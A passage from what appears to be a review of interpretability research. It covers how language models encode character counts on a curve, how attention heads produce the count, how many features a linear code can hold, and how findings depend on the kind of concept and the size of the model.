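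Fitting the curve into six dimensions produces a regular pattern of interference. Neighbouring counts have similar vectors, more distant counts have negative cosine similarity, and still more distant ones have positive cosine similarity again. A readout for one count therefore also responds weakly to some distant counts, as the angles between their vectors predict. These responses do little harm because the attention step that compares the count with the line width filters them out.

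Together, ten dictionary entries cover the curve, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55. Someone who labelled one of these entries "far into the line" would record misses at higher counts, where the next entry is active instead, even though the model's count was right.

Several attention heads jointly produce the count. Five in the first layer together explain 93% of its variance, and 11 across the first two layers explain 97%. Each first-layer head contributes an almost straight line, and the curve appears only when their outputs are summed.

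Gurnee and colleagues used this circuit to cause errors. Some of the counting heads normally attend to the previous line break. In code diffs, they also attend to the marker "@@", after which it makes sense to restart the count. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, the heads attended to it, which disrupted the model's prediction of a line break.

Most of the 180 other two-character strings tested had only moderate effects. The few that did serious damage were mostly related to code, and the damage correlated with how much a string diverted the heads' attention. Finding this weakness required knowing what the heads do in other kinds of text, and the shape of the curve would not have revealed it.

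A helix may also fit a model's character-count curve only over a limited range. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found that an idealised helix explained only 18% of the curve's variance for counts from 20 to 300. Fine-tuning the model to match the helix left an average line-breaking error of 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after fine-tuning on line breaking itself.

### How many features a linear code can hold

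In principle, models have plenty of room for separate feature directions if few features are active at once, so a lack of room may not be why they use curves and subspaces. Garg and colleagues prove that the number of features that linear readouts can recover grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The main constraint is how many features are active at once, because the number of dimensions needed grows roughly with the square of that number.

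Their construction gives a sense of scale. To keep every readout within 0.5 of the true strength, all overlaps have to stay below μ = 0.5/k. Random directions in d dimensions can achieve this for up to about e^(dμ²/4) features. With 4,096 dimensions, that gives:

| Features active at once | Features the construction can hold |
|---|---|
| 3 | about 2 trillion |
| 4 | about 9 million |
| 5 | about 28,000 |
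| 6 | about 1,200, fewer than the 4,096 that right angles allow |

The construction has to work for the worst possible combination of features, so a layer may hold far more features if it only has to be right on most inputs. Garg and colleagues show that nearly the same lower limit applies when each readout has a threshold and only has to decide whether a feature is present.

The number of features a layer can hold therefore depends far more on how many are active at once than on anything else in the formula. Researchers don't have a reliable estimate of how many are active at once in large models, because their estimates come from dictionaries whose sparsity they chose themselves.

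A model with spare capacity may not give each value its own direction. Claude 3.5 Haiku packs character counts into six dimensions, although separate directions would be easy to use because only one of the 150 values applies at a time. Gurnee and colleagues explain this as a compromise between saving dimensions and keeping neighbouring counts apart.

### Kind of concept and size of model

Single directions have worked best for yes-or-no properties that decide what a model does next, such as whether to refuse, whether to decline for lack of knowledge, or which way to turn. This is partly expected, because the choice between two outputs in the last layer depends on only one number, the activation's projection onto the difference between their directions. The reasons for the decision may still occupy many dimensions in earlier layers, as the different kinds of refusal suggest.

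A single direction captures quantities and broad categories less well. Character counts take six dimensions, and the deception probes that transferred between datasets needed 8 to 15 components. The angle between two directions is therefore a poor summary of how such concepts might interfere.

The effect of model size is much less clear. Geometry predicted errors best in the tiny gridworld model, and the most distributed feature was found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But the studies also covered different concepts, and the failure of the "cryptographic keys" explanation in GPT-2 small shows that simple explanations can fail even in small models.

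Huang and colleagues offer a limited comparison between models. On familiar versions of the country task, counterfactual simulation scored 0.892 with an 8-billion-parameter base model and 0.877 with a 13-billion-parameter chat model from an earlier generation. They did not run it on a 70-billion-parameter model because it required too much computation. The most capable model in any of these studies, Claude 3.5 Haiku, dates from 2024, so these studies do not show how today's strongest models store the same features.

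Researchers also tend to pick cases that are likely to work. Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying tasks that a model performs consistently well, because these are more likely to have clear mechanisms. This is good advice for working out how a mechanism operates, but it makes published cases tidier than typical features.

Even the character count was hard to find. The researchers first looked for it with probes, which went badly because they didn't know that the model tracks the current count separately from the line width. The ten counting entries came from a dictionary of 10 million, and their roles became clear only after tests on specially constructed text.

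A case study can show how an error arises, but not how common such errors are. To find out, researchers would have to choose features at random before studying them, try to locate each one by the same procedure, and count both failures and successes.
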